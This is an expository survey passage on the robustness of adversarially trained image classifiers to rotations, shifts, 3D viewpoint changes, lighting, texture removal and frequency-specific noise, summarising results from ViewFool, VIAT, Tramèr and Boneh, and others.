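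The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network looks much weaker than the standard one under the gradient attack, but slightly stronger under grid search, which is the more reliable test.

The standard ImageNet network misclassifies many rotated and shifted images even when their corners aren't cut off. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, grid search still reduced the network's accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38%.

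### Standard and adversarially trained networks under the same attack

Two other groups ran similar grid searches. Tramèr and Boneh used the same ranges as Engstrom and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) used a coarser grid of 300 combinations. Its networks were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's output differs between an image and its perturbed version. The table gives percentage accuracy under grid search.

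| Images | Source | Standard | ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Engstrom and colleagues | 26.02 | 1.20 |
| MNIST | Tramèr and Boneh | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | Rowe and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom and colleagues | 2.80 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tramèr and Boneh | 5.9 | about 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rowe and colleagues | 25.94 | 18.51 |

The ℓ∞-trained network did worse than the standard one in only two of the six comparisons. The clearest case is Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST result, where shifts caused the lower accuracy. Against shifts alone, the standard network kept 89.80% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 34.13%. Against rotations alone, they scored 70.98% and 72.03%. Engstrom and colleagues used a design that averages its responses over all positions before the last layer, which may have made the standard network unusually tolerant of shifts. Tramèr and Boneh used a different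 design, and their standard network failed on every image.

A grid search can't show much about which network is more sensitive when both have accuracy close to zero, but random transformations leave more room for a difference. Under random rotations and shifts together, Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network kept 66% of its clean accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one kept 73%. Under random rotations alone, the standard network kept 81% and the ℓ∞-trained one kept 78%. These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish that adversarial training weakens robustness to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to noise and robustness to spatial changes are largely independent. They did not test an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

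### Does more noise training mean less tolerance of rotation?

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, looked for a gradual trend. They measured the rate of invariance, the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after a random rotation or shift, and varied the rotation range from 0° to ±180°. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

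As networks were trained against larger ℓ∞ budgets, their rate of invariance to rotations and shifts fell progressively. Networks trained on larger random rotations and shifts tolerated those changes better but became less robust to noise. The trend persisted when TRADES replaced PGD training.

This is better evidence of a trade-off than the grid searches because it covers a series of budgets and avoids worst-case attacks that defeat every network. But a lower rate of invariance could reflect either a specific weakness to rotation or the lower accuracy and certainty that larger budgets usually bring. The rate also doesn't measure whether the predictions were correct, and full invariance isn't always desirable, because a 6 turned by 180° becomes a 9.

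Kamath and colleagues also compared ordinary CNNs with group-equivariant CNNs (GCNNs). An ordinary CNN applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a pattern that shifts produces the same response in a new place. A GCNN also shares weights across orientations, so its responses change predictably when the image turns by one of a fixed set of angles, but it still needs rotated training images to become fully tolerant of rotation. Both designs lost robustness to noise as the rotations in their training grew larger, so building in the symmetry did not remove the trade-off. They used conventional architectures for the opposite experiment, where they increased the noise budget, so that experiment doesn't show whether a GCNN would keep its tolerance of rotation under adversarial training.

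The design seems to help against spatial attacks themselves. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested three kinds of rotation-equivariant network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks built for a fixed set of angles were significantly more robust to small rotations and shifts, and marginally more robust to local distortions.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) reports a much larger drop. On CIFAR-10, the standard network scored 57.28% against rotations, shifts and similar transformations of the whole image, while the PGD-trained network scored 18.94%, both averaged over several attack strengths. But Sun and colleagues chose the transformations with a gradient attack, and Engstrom and colleagues found a similar gap with a gradient attack that disappeared when they used grid search. Much of the drop may therefore arise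 only because gradient attacks work better on adversarially trained networks.

Sun and colleagues also tested flow-based attacks, which bend the image locally by moving individual pixels slightly. PGD training raised the CIFAR-10 score against these attacks from 9.34% to 72.29%. Adversarial training can therefore help with some geometric changes, at least when they are local and the attack uses gradients.

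### A task in which no classifier can resist both

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a conflict between noise and spatial robustness is unavoidable in an artificial task. They adapted the toy problem with one strong feature and many weak ones by arranging the features on a grid, like pixels. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features follow bell curves:

- The strong feature has mean y and standard deviation 1/α.
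- Each of the d weak features has mean yα/√d and standard deviation 1.
- The noise attacker can change every feature by up to 2α/√d.
- The spatial attacker can swap the strong feature into any of N positions.

Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give seven horizontal and seven vertical options, so N is 49. Suppose α is 2 and there are 200 weak features. When the label is +1, the strong feature averages 1 and each weak feature averages 0.14. The noise attacker can change each feature by 0.28, which moves the weak averages from 0.14 to −0.14 but only lowers the strong average from 1 to 0.72.

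These are the error rates of two possible classifiers, one that uses only the strong feature and one that uses only the weak features outside the 49 positions. The first two low figures come from Tramèr and Boneh, and the high ones follow from the same assumptions.

| Classifier uses | Error under noise | Error under shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | At most 8% | Nearly 100% |
| Weak features outside the 49 positions | About 96% | At most 5% |
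| Nothing (always answers +1) | 50% | 50% |

The classifier in the top row depends on the strong feature being in one position. The spatial attacker moves that feature and puts a misleading weak one in its place. The classifier in the middle row doesn't use the 49 positions, so the spatial attacker can't affect it, but the noise attacker can reverse every feature it uses.

A cleverer classifier might combine the two strategies. Theorem 2 rules this out by showing that the average error over the two attacks is at least

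1/2 − O(1/√N)

As the number of positions N grows, the O(1/√N) term shrinks, so the lowest possible average error approaches that of guessing. For 49 positions, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the average error is at least about 42.5%.

The proof works by making two inputs with opposite labels look alike. If the noise attacker reverses the weak features of an input labelled −1, the result has a strong feature that suggests −1 and weak features that suggest +1.

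For an input labelled +1, the spatial attacker moves the strong feature to one of the 49 positions, where the weak features vary so much that a value near 1 hardly stands out. The attacker then moves a value that looks like a strong feature for −1 into the original place. This result also has an apparent strong feature for −1 and weak features for +1. A classifier can't reliably tell the two results apart, so any answer it gives will be wrong for one of them.

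### What the proof leaves open

The result depends on the strong feature being a single number with no surrounding context to identify it. In a photograph, a shift moves all the pixels together, so a dog's snout keeps its shape and its position relative to the eyes. A CNN can detect that shape at any position. The spatial attacker in the proof can swap one feature without moving the others, which no real rotation does. The noise budget in the proof is also just large enough to reverse every weak feature.

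Even within the task, the theorem implies only that noise training can't fix a network's weakness to shifts, not that it makes the network weaker than standard training does. When α is 2 and d is 200, the most accurate classifier for unperturbed inputs gives the strong feature 28 times as much weight as each weak one. By a rough calculation, the spatial attacker would already fool that classifier on about nine inputs in ten.

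Kamath and colleagues proved a related result in which the strong feature stays in place, like the centre pixel of a rotating image, and the weak features move around it. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, and accuracy under noise is at least 1 − η, then accuracy under random rotations is at most ηp/(1 − p). When p is 0.5, the two accuracies add up to at most 100%. The conflict is much less severe when p is 0.9, since a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 90% on both.

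### Training on the worst of ten rotations

Networks can learn to handle rotations and shifts if the training images include them. The obvious method is to transform each training image at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. They also tried voting, in which the trained network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of an image and gives the most common answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

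| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62 | 2.80 | 75.96 | 31.42 |
| Random transformations | 90.02 | 58.90 | 65.96 | 32.90 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34 | 69.17 | 76.14 | 52.76 |
| Worst-of-10 with voting | 93.38 | 77.33 | 74.92 | 56.45 |

On ImageNet, training with random transformations lowered clean accuracy by ten points and barely improved accuracy against grid search. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy against grid search by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) claims gains on both measures.

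The main drawback is the extra computing time. Each training image needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, which makes training take about six times as long. Searching a full grid for every image could multiply training time by 100 or even 1,000. Voting also slows every prediction.

Some of the improvement may be specific to the black corners that the attack creates. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random transformations with black corners scored 59.87% under grid search with black corners, but 40.55% when mirrored parts of the image filled the corners. Alternating between black and mirrored corners during training gave 56.95% with black corners and 52.60% with mirrored ones.

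### Training against noise and rotation together

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on both noise attacks and rotation-and-shift attacks, using whichever had the higher loss for each image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network withstood both attacks on 65.7% of test images. Networks trained on each attack separately scored 71.0% against noise and about 83% against rotations and shifts, so a single network with no trade-off could have reached 71.0% at best. The combined network was about five points below that. On MNIST, the gap was about eight points, with 83.8% compared to a possible 91.4%.

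This tradeoff may be avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the spatial attack on CIFAR-10 can be recognized by the black corners it leaves in images. A simple rule could send images with black corners to the spatially robust network and all others to the noise-robust one, which would achieve the best possible average robustness over the two attacks. The jointly trained networks did not learn this rule, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that this may indicate a limitation of adversarial training.

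Sun and colleagues tried to find a better balance with Pareto adversarial training, named after Pareto optimality, where improving on one goal means getting worse on another. Their method adds up four losses, one on clean images and one each for noise, flow-based attacks, and rotations and shifts. At each training step, it recalculates the weights to keep the weighted losses close together while holding the combined attack loss at a chosen level.

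On CIFAR-10, the balanced network scored 51.65% against noise and 66.36% against rotations and shifts. This was a small improvement over averaging the attack losses, which gave 49.68% and 64.98%. A network trained against noise alone scored 70.24% against noise, almost 19 points higher than the balanced network.

The advantage was larger when Sun and colleagues used stronger noise in training. With this noise, averaging lowered clean accuracy to 56.39%, while one version of Pareto training kept it at 79.69%. That version also scored 16 points higher than averaging against rotations and shifts, but five points lower against noise. All the rotation scores are probably too high because they come from gradient attacks.

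Kamath and colleagues found that when they trained a network in two stages, first on noise and then on rotations or the reverse, it lost much of what it had learned in the first stage. A curriculum that adds noise to randomly transformed images, and gradually makes both the noise and the transformations harder, gave a consistently better balance between the two kinds of robustness across their datasets and models.

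Rowe and colleagues also tested a harder threat model, in which the attacker rotates and shifts the image, then adds noise. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with a high weight on the TRADES penalty.

| Trained against | Clean | Noise | Rotation and shift | Both on the same image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 3.52 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 |
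| The worse of the two for each image | 84.72 | 50.66 | 77.39 | 14.25 |
| Noise, rotation and shift, or both, chosen at random | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 35.33 |

Compared with noise training, training on the worse of the two attacks raised accuracy under rotations and shifts by 59 points. It lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points under noise and by almost nothing on clean images. The noise-trained network came from the original TRADES project, so other differences in training may explain small gaps in accuracy, but not a gain of 59 points. Ordinary adversarially trained networks are therefore weak to rotation mostly because their training leaves it out.

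Resisting both changes on the same image is much harder. Rowe and colleagues proved that in a version of Tramèr and Boneh's task, no linear classifier can do better than guessing against an attacker who combines them, although a linear classifier can be over 99% accurate on the clean inputs. Deep networks can do better, but the best one in the table failed on almost two-thirds of the images.

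## How do adversarially trained classifiers cope with unusual 3D viewpoints and lighting?

Both adversarially trained and standard classifiers do poorly on objects seen from unusual viewpoints. Published tests show that training against small pixel changes doesn't solve this problem, but they don't show that it makes the problem worse. Training on the viewpoints that cause errors helps a great deal with rendered objects and a little with photographs. There is much less evidence about lighting.

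### Turning an object and turning its picture

An object that turns in space reveals some surfaces and hides others. A distant camera facing a bus exactly side-on captures only its side, which is 10 metres long. If the bus is 2.5 metres wide and turns by 45°, the side appears 7.1 metres wide (10 × cos 45°) and the front adds 1.8 metres (2.5 × sin 45°). After 90°, only the front is visible. Rotating, shifting or stretching the side-on photograph could not produce the windscreen, because the photograph doesn't contain it.

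Viewpoints that cause misclassification are harder to find than picture rotations that do. Engstrom and colleagues could try 775 rotations and shifts of any photograph, but searching over viewpoints requires knowing what the object looks like from every side. Earlier viewpoint searches used synthetic 3D models, while *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that also works on real objects.

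### How ViewFool searches

ViewFool first reconstructs the object as a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a small neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. To compute one pixel, a program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours c of the points along it:

pixel colour = Σ T · α · c

Here α is the opacity of a point, which rises with its density, and T is the share of light that gets past all the points in front of it. If a ray meets a red point with an opacity of 0.2 and then a solid blue one, the pixel is 20% red and 80% blue. Training adjusts the network until its renderings match about 100 images taken from known positions. The NeRF can then render the object from new positions.

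Three numbers set the camera's position, and three angles let it circle the object completely, move up and over it, and tilt the picture by up to 30° either way. Dong and colleagues limited the ranges so that people could still recognise the object.

The search looks for a whole distribution p of harmful viewpoints v instead of a single one:

max over p of E [ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p)

R(v) is the rendered image, f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss. H is the entropy of the viewpoint distribution, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ is the weight given to H. Without the entropy term, the solution would be the single viewpoint with the highest loss. That would be of little use in the real world, because nobody can place a camera exactly and a flaw in the reconstruction might have caused the error. With λ at 0.01, the standard deviation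 of the angle around the object was 21.6°, compared with 4.6° when λ was zero.

PGD would follow the gradient of the loss, but computing it through a NeRF takes more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 400 by 400 image. ViewFool therefore uses only the classifier's outputs. It samples 50 viewpoints, checks how badly the classifier does on each, moves the sampling distribution towards the worst ones, and repeats this 100 times.

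### Error rates on harmful viewpoints

Dong and colleagues tested two standard networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on 100 synthetic objects such as cars, chairs and street signs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others instead of sliding filters across the image. The table shows the percentage of images the networks misclassified.

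| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to build the NeRFs | 19.28 | 20.72 |
| Random viewpoints within the limits | 53.98 | 47.52 |
| Viewpoints sampled from the harmful distribution | 88.79 | 82.14 |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF rendering | 98 | 92 |
| Centre of the distribution, original 3D model | 91 | 88 |

The networks misclassified about half of the random views, which means much of the weakness appears without any search. The last two rows show that reconstruction errors explain only a small part of the failures.

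In another experiment, Dong and colleagues restricted the angles and kept the camera's position parameters fixed. These are the ResNet-50's error rates in per cent.

| What the search could change | Harmful distribution | Its centre |
|---|---|---|
| Angle around the object, full circle | 66.46 | 77 |
| Angle up and over the object, 140° range | 75.21 | 81 |
| Tilt of the picture, up to 30° either way | 59.64 | 64 |
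| All three, each within a quarter of its range | 68.57 | 79 |
| All three, full range | 84.25 | 96 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to everyday use. The camera could move only 45° either way around the object and 17.5° up or down from level, and tilt only 7.5°. Not all of these angles are unusual, yet the search still found a view that the network misclassified for 79 of the 100 objects. But Dong and colleagues don't report how often the network failed from the level, head-on starting position, so it isn't clear how much of each error rate comes from moving the camera.

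They also compared 3D viewpoint changes with flat transformations of the picture. A search that could tilt, shift and zoom but not move around or over the object found views that made the ResNet-50 misclassify 85% of objects. The full search raised this to 98%. Flat transformations therefore cause most of the errors, but changes in which surfaces are visible add more.

To test real objects, Dong and colleagues photographed eight with a phone, built a NeRF of each, and filmed them from near the harmful viewpoint. The ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of them, including a shoe, a keyboard and a pineapple. It classified the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame, perhaps because an orange looks much the same from any side.

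### Do the same views fool other networks?

Views found on the ResNet-50 also fooled nine other networks, with error rates from 59.62% for Swin-B, a transformer, to 90.37% for Mixer-B, which uses neither convolutions nor a transformer's attention mechanism. These rates may overstate how well the views transfer from one network to another, because a network that fails on most views anyway will also fail on most of the transferred ones.

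Error rates on random views provide a rough baseline. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) measured them on a different set of objects, so the comparisons are approximate. EfficientNet-B0 misclassified 79.18% of random views, close to its 82.62% error rate on views transferred from the ResNet-50. Swin-B misclassified only 19.88% of random views, so its 59.62% error rate on transferred views is much better evidence of transfer. None of the nine networks were adversarially trained.

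### A search with several peaks

An object can have several separate regions of harmful viewpoints. A chair, for example, might be hard to recognise from directly above and also from behind. ViewFool's distribution has a single peak, so it tends to settle on one region. Ruan and colleagues replaced it with a mixture of K Gaussian distributions:

p(u) = Σ ωₖ · N(u; μₖ, σₖ²)

Each component has its own centre μₖ, spread σₖ and weight ωₖ, and the weights add up to one. Another function converts u into camera settings within the allowed limits. The GMVFool search adjusts all the centres, spreads and weights together. If an object has fewer harmful regions than there are components, the extra components overlap or lose their weight.

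With five components, GMVFool fooled a ResNet-50 about as often as ViewFool did (91.56% compared with 91.50%), but the entropy of its viewpoints rose from −10.14 to −0.69. Assuming natural logarithms, that means the spread was roughly five times as wide in each of the six camera settings. GMVFool also uses a faster version of NeRF and takes three minutes per object on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for the original ViewFool.

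### The two benchmarks

Both teams turned the harmful viewpoints they found into fixed test sets, so other researchers could test a network without repeating the search. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended paper, gives some details of the larger set.

| | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects | 100 | 1,000 |
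| ImageNet classes | 85 | 100 |
| Images | 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Search method | ViewFool | GMVFool |
| Network used to find the views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| Networks tested | 40 | 40 |
| Best accuracy without viewpoint training | 49.85% | 29.37% |

On ImageNet-V, most of the 40 networks had 70–80% accuracy on natural views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on the harmful views. ViT-H, a very large vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the highest accuracy on both sets. Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones of the same design, and transformers did better than CNNs.

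Models trained on images paired with text also struggled. Ruan and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-V+ ranged from 2.51% for a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 to 57.92% for the largest version of BLIP-2. That BLIP-2 model had 83.76% accuracy on less harmful views from the same collection of objects.

Both sets of 40 networks included adversarially trained ones from Salman and colleagues, the same source that Moayeri and colleagues used for their background tests. Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training and special data augmentation "do not obtain good results" on ImageNet-V, and Ruan and colleagues report that such networks also perform poorly on ImageNet-V+.

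### Worse, or just no better?

The benchmarks show that pixel-based adversarial training fails to make a network robust to viewpoint, but they don't show that it makes a network less robust than standard training does. Nearly every network performed poorly on these tests, and neither team discusses whether each adversarially trained network scored above or below the standard network of the same architecture. Their reported results are also compatible with a small improvement from adversarial training.

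Even a direct comparison of scores could mislead, because ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ each contain views chosen to fool one particular standard network. When Ruan and colleagues attacked two standard networks separately, ViT-B/16 kept 29.10% accuracy and a ResNet-50 only 8.98%. On ImageNet-V+, whose views target ViT-B/16, the order reversed, with 11.80% for ViT-B/16 and 15.74% for the ResNet-50. ImageNet-V puts the standard ResNet-50 at the same disadvantage. If an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored higher there, the reason might only be that the views weren't chosen to fool it.

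Other factors could work against adversarially trained networks in these tests. The networks have lower clean accuracy, so they would probably make more mistakes from any viewpoint. All images in ImageNet-V have a plain white background, which keeps scenery from affecting the result. However, a plain green background lowered the race car's probability in Perturber, and white might have a similar effect. ImageNet-V also leaves out animals and other objects that change shape, so it contains nothing like Perturber's dog.

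So the evidence that adversarial training makes classifiers less robust to viewpoint changes still comes from Sietzen and colleagues' fluctuation scores and Moayeri and colleagues' ObjectNet results. This evidence is weak because the fluctuation scores don't measure errors and ObjectNet varies backgrounds as well as viewpoints.

A fair test would run GMVFool separately on each adversarially trained network and on a standard network of similar clean accuracy, using only objects that both recognise from a natural viewpoint. This would be feasible, since each object takes three minutes of computing.

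### Training on the harmful viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues extend adversarial training to camera viewpoints with a method called viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). It uses Mądry and colleagues' objective, but the inner step finds a distribution of harmful viewpoints for each object instead of a pixel perturbation for each image.

Ruan and colleagues built IM3D, a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects, with ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They used nine objects per class for training and kept one for testing. They started with networks that already had standard training on photographs from these classes, then trained them for another 60 epochs on a mixture of ordinary photographs and harmful views, in a ratio of 32 to 1.

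A full search for every object in every epoch would take too long, so after an initial search for all objects, Ruan and colleagues updated the viewpoints of only one randomly chosen object per class in each epoch. They also found that harmful viewpoints became less varied late in training, which made the network adapt to too narrow a range. They therefore sometimes rendered an object from viewpoints found for another object of the same class. This works because similar objects tend to have similar harmful viewpoints. For example, four different sofas had high losses at much the same angles.

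The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained with VIAT and networks trained by simply adding natural or random rendered views to the training data. "Harmful views" are those that GMVFool found for each trained network.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, harmful views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 29.10 |
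| Natural views added | 85.76 | 19.30 | 92.78 | 46.48 |
| Random views added | 85.82 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 67.34 |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.66 | 58.75 | 92.70 | 82.03 |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.70 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 83.13 |

VIAT raised both networks' accuracy on harmful views by more than 50 points and hardly changed their accuracy on ordinary photographs, where ViT-B/16 lost 0.32 points and the ResNet-50 gained 0.10. Training against pixel noise lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs much more, probably in part because it usually perturbs every training image, whereas these networks were trained mostly on unaltered photographs.

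Random views account for about half of the gain for the ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16. Searching for harmful views clearly adds more. The mixture of Gaussians adds only about one point over ViewFool in this test, too little to mean much with around 100 test objects. Its advantage was larger against ViewFool's attack, at 4.7 points for the ResNet-50 and 3.3 for ViT-B/16.

On ImageNet-V+, ViT-B/16 reached 75.49% after VIAT, far above the 29.37% of the best network without it. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the table because ImageNet-V+ uses objects from IM3D, and VIAT trains on nine-tenths of that collection, so the network had probably been trained on many of the test objects. It also had only 100 classes to distinguish, while the 40 other networks were trained on all 1,000. The results for held-out objects show that the benefits of VIAT carry over to new objects of the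 same classes. Earlier viewpoint training by Alcorn and colleagues (2019) helped only with objects used in training, according to Ruan and colleagues.

The gains on ImageNet-V+ also depended on the architecture. Ruan and colleagues applied VIAT to eight networks. The five CNNs improved by 14 to 24 points and ended between 27% and 36%. The three transformers improved by 44 to 64 points and ended between 61% and 79%.

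### Smaller gains on photographs

The improvement is smaller on test images that aren't renderings of this kind. These are a ResNet-50's accuracies, in per cent, on classes that overlap with its training classes.

| Test images | Standard | VIAT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V (rendered, harmful views) | 28.15 | 38.96 |
| ObjectNet (household objects at unusual angles) | 35.92 | 37.39 |
| CO3D (everyday objects from many sides) | 64.68 | 66.04 |
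| Objectron, cameras | 81.42 | 86.93 |
| Objectron, chairs | 38.82 | 39.75 |
| Objectron, shoes | 76.28 | 76.73 |

Objectron consists of videos that people filmed while moving around an object. VIAT helped in every row, but by only 0.5 to 5.5 points on the real images. Some of the difference is expected, since people rarely film objects from the worst possible angle, which leaves less to gain. But a standard ResNet-50 misclassified almost two-thirds of the ObjectNet images, and VIAT corrected few of those errors. The network may have partly learned to recognise this style of rendering from many sides, or backgrounds and other differences may cause most of the mistakes on ObjectNet.

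### A guarantee for small camera movements

Resisting GMVFool doesn't guarantee that no harmful viewpoint exists, since a better search might find one. Ruan and colleagues therefore adapted randomized smoothing, a method that can give a guarantee with high probability. The smoothed classifier views the object from many slightly different camera positions, drawn at random with a standard deviation σ, and averages the results. If its leading class has an average score of at least pA, its answer stays the same for any camera change of length up to

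r = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.1 and pA at 90%, the guaranteed radius r is 0.1 × 1.28, or about 0.13. Each camera setting is scaled to its allowed range, so a radius of 0.1 covers moving the camera 18° around the object, moving it 7° up or down, or tilting it 3°, but not all three at once.

With VIAT, the smoothed ResNet-50 classified 77% of objects correctly, up from 41%. VIAT also raised the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for the ResNet-50, or from about 19° to 27° around the object, and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. These guarantees apply to the reconstructed object and start from one natural viewpoint, so they cover only a small part of the full circle that GMVFool can search.

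### Lighting, and failures within the training range

Moving a light doesn't change an object's outline, but it changes the shading, shadows and highlights. A matte surface that directly faces a lamp loses half its brightness when the lamp moves 60° to the side at the same distance. If pixel values were proportional to brightness, a value of 0.6 would fall to 0.3, a change about 19 times as large as the usual ImageNet perturbation limit of 4/255. Other parts of the object would become brighter, so a uniform brightness correction couldn't undo the change.

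ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ don't test changes in lighting. The NeRFs used to render their images store colours as they appeared under the original lights, and the search varies only six camera parameters. Dong and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues (2019), who fooled classifiers by changing the illumination, rotation and position of synthetic objects.

The rarity of such angles and lighting in training photographs may not fully explain these failures. In *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a large set of rendered images with widely varied camera and light positions. They often found small changes to the camera or lights, within the training range, that made a network misclassify an object it had just classified correctly. Broad coverage alone is therefore not enough to prevent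 such failures, which fits the gap between random views and VIAT in Ruan and colleagues' results. The study doesn't show whether adversarial training against pixel noise would make them more or less common.

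## Which other image changes do they handle better, and which worse?

Adversarially trained classifiers usually handle most kinds of noise, and the loss of texture or fine detail, better than standard classifiers do. They handle fog and changes to the coarse structure of a scene worse. Both differences probably arise because these networks give more weight to large shapes and broad patterns and less to fine detail.

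### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely more on shape or texture by using pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly name the shape, whereas standard CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly name the texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) calls a classifier shape-biased or texture-biased according to which it prefers. The original test has 1,280 of these pictures, according to *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), and compares how often a network gives the shape's label with how often it gives the texture's.

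In Perturber, Sietzen and colleagues removed a dog's texture, leaving a smooth surface. The standard model then classified the dog as a piggy bank, while the adversarially trained model classified it as a Siberian husky. Giving the dog a cat's texture made the standard model predict cat breeds, but giving it a cat's shape while keeping the dog's texture did not. This is only one scene, but larger tests show the same difference.

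Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18s on three image collections, including Caltech-256. For each collection, they trained nine networks adversarially and one in the standard way. As a control, they also undertrained another standard network so that its clean accuracy was about as low as that of some adversarially trained ones. The background and rotation tests lacked this control.

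They changed the test images in several ways. One was to repaint each image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the texture but keeps the overall shape. Another was to push every pixel value v towards 0 or 1:

new value = 1/2 + sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2

A saturation level p of 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 8, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83. At level 1,024, it becomes almost exactly 1, and the image keeps its contours but loses most of its shading and texture. Zhang and Zhu also cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture.

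The table gives results for Caltech-256. Each figure below the first row is the percentage of images still classified correctly after the change, out of those the network classified correctly before it.

| Test images | Standard | Standard, undertrained | Trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (clean accuracy) | 83.32 | 69.04 | 66.41 |
| Repainted | 16.83 | 9.75 | 19.75 |
| Saturated, level 1,024 | 20.03 | 23.08 | 51.91 |
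| Shuffled, 2 × 2 pieces | 84.76 | 75.59 | 58.13 |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 pieces | 51.50 | 33.41 | 20.14 |

All nine adversarially trained networks did better than both standard networks on repainted and heavily saturated images, and the same was true on Tiny ImageNet. Low clean accuracy can't explain this, because the undertrained network also had low clean accuracy but didn't show the same gains.

The improvement on repainted images is modest, and even the best network misclassified more than three-quarters of them. The improvement appears even at very small perturbation budgets. The network trained at ℓ∞ 1/255 scored 22.07%, slightly more than the one trained at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was only four points below the standard network's. But accuracy on saturated images rose steadily with the budget, from 34.80% at 1/255 to 51.91% at 8/255.

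The shuffling results fit the same explanation, since a network that relies on overall shape should do worse when shuffling destroys that shape. However, the undertrained network also did worse than the fully trained one. With 4 × 4 pieces, that difference accounts for 18 of the 31 points between the standard network and the adversarially trained one. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may cause errors in a network that relies on contours. In Perturber, the standard model still predicted a dog breed after Sietzen and colleagues cut the dog scene into a 7 × 7 grid and shuffled it.

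Other kinds of training can also reduce texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to training images reduces it substantially, while random cropping increases it. Sietzen and colleagues' Stylized-ImageNet model, which was not adversarially trained, also recognised the untextured dog as a dog.

### Coarse and fine detail

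Texture is mostly fine detail, which can be described more precisely in terms of spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each made of parallel light and dark stripes. Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and capture gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and capture fur, grain and sharp edges. Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content.

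Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive CIFAR-10 networks are to each frequency. They added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 test images:

altered image = X + r · v · U

U is the wave pattern, scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1. The factor v, here 4, sets the size of the change, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Repeating the test for every frequency produces a map of error rates.

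The standard network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies but somewhat worse at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues also tested random noise, keeping its size fixed and varying its frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) found the same contrast, according to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023).

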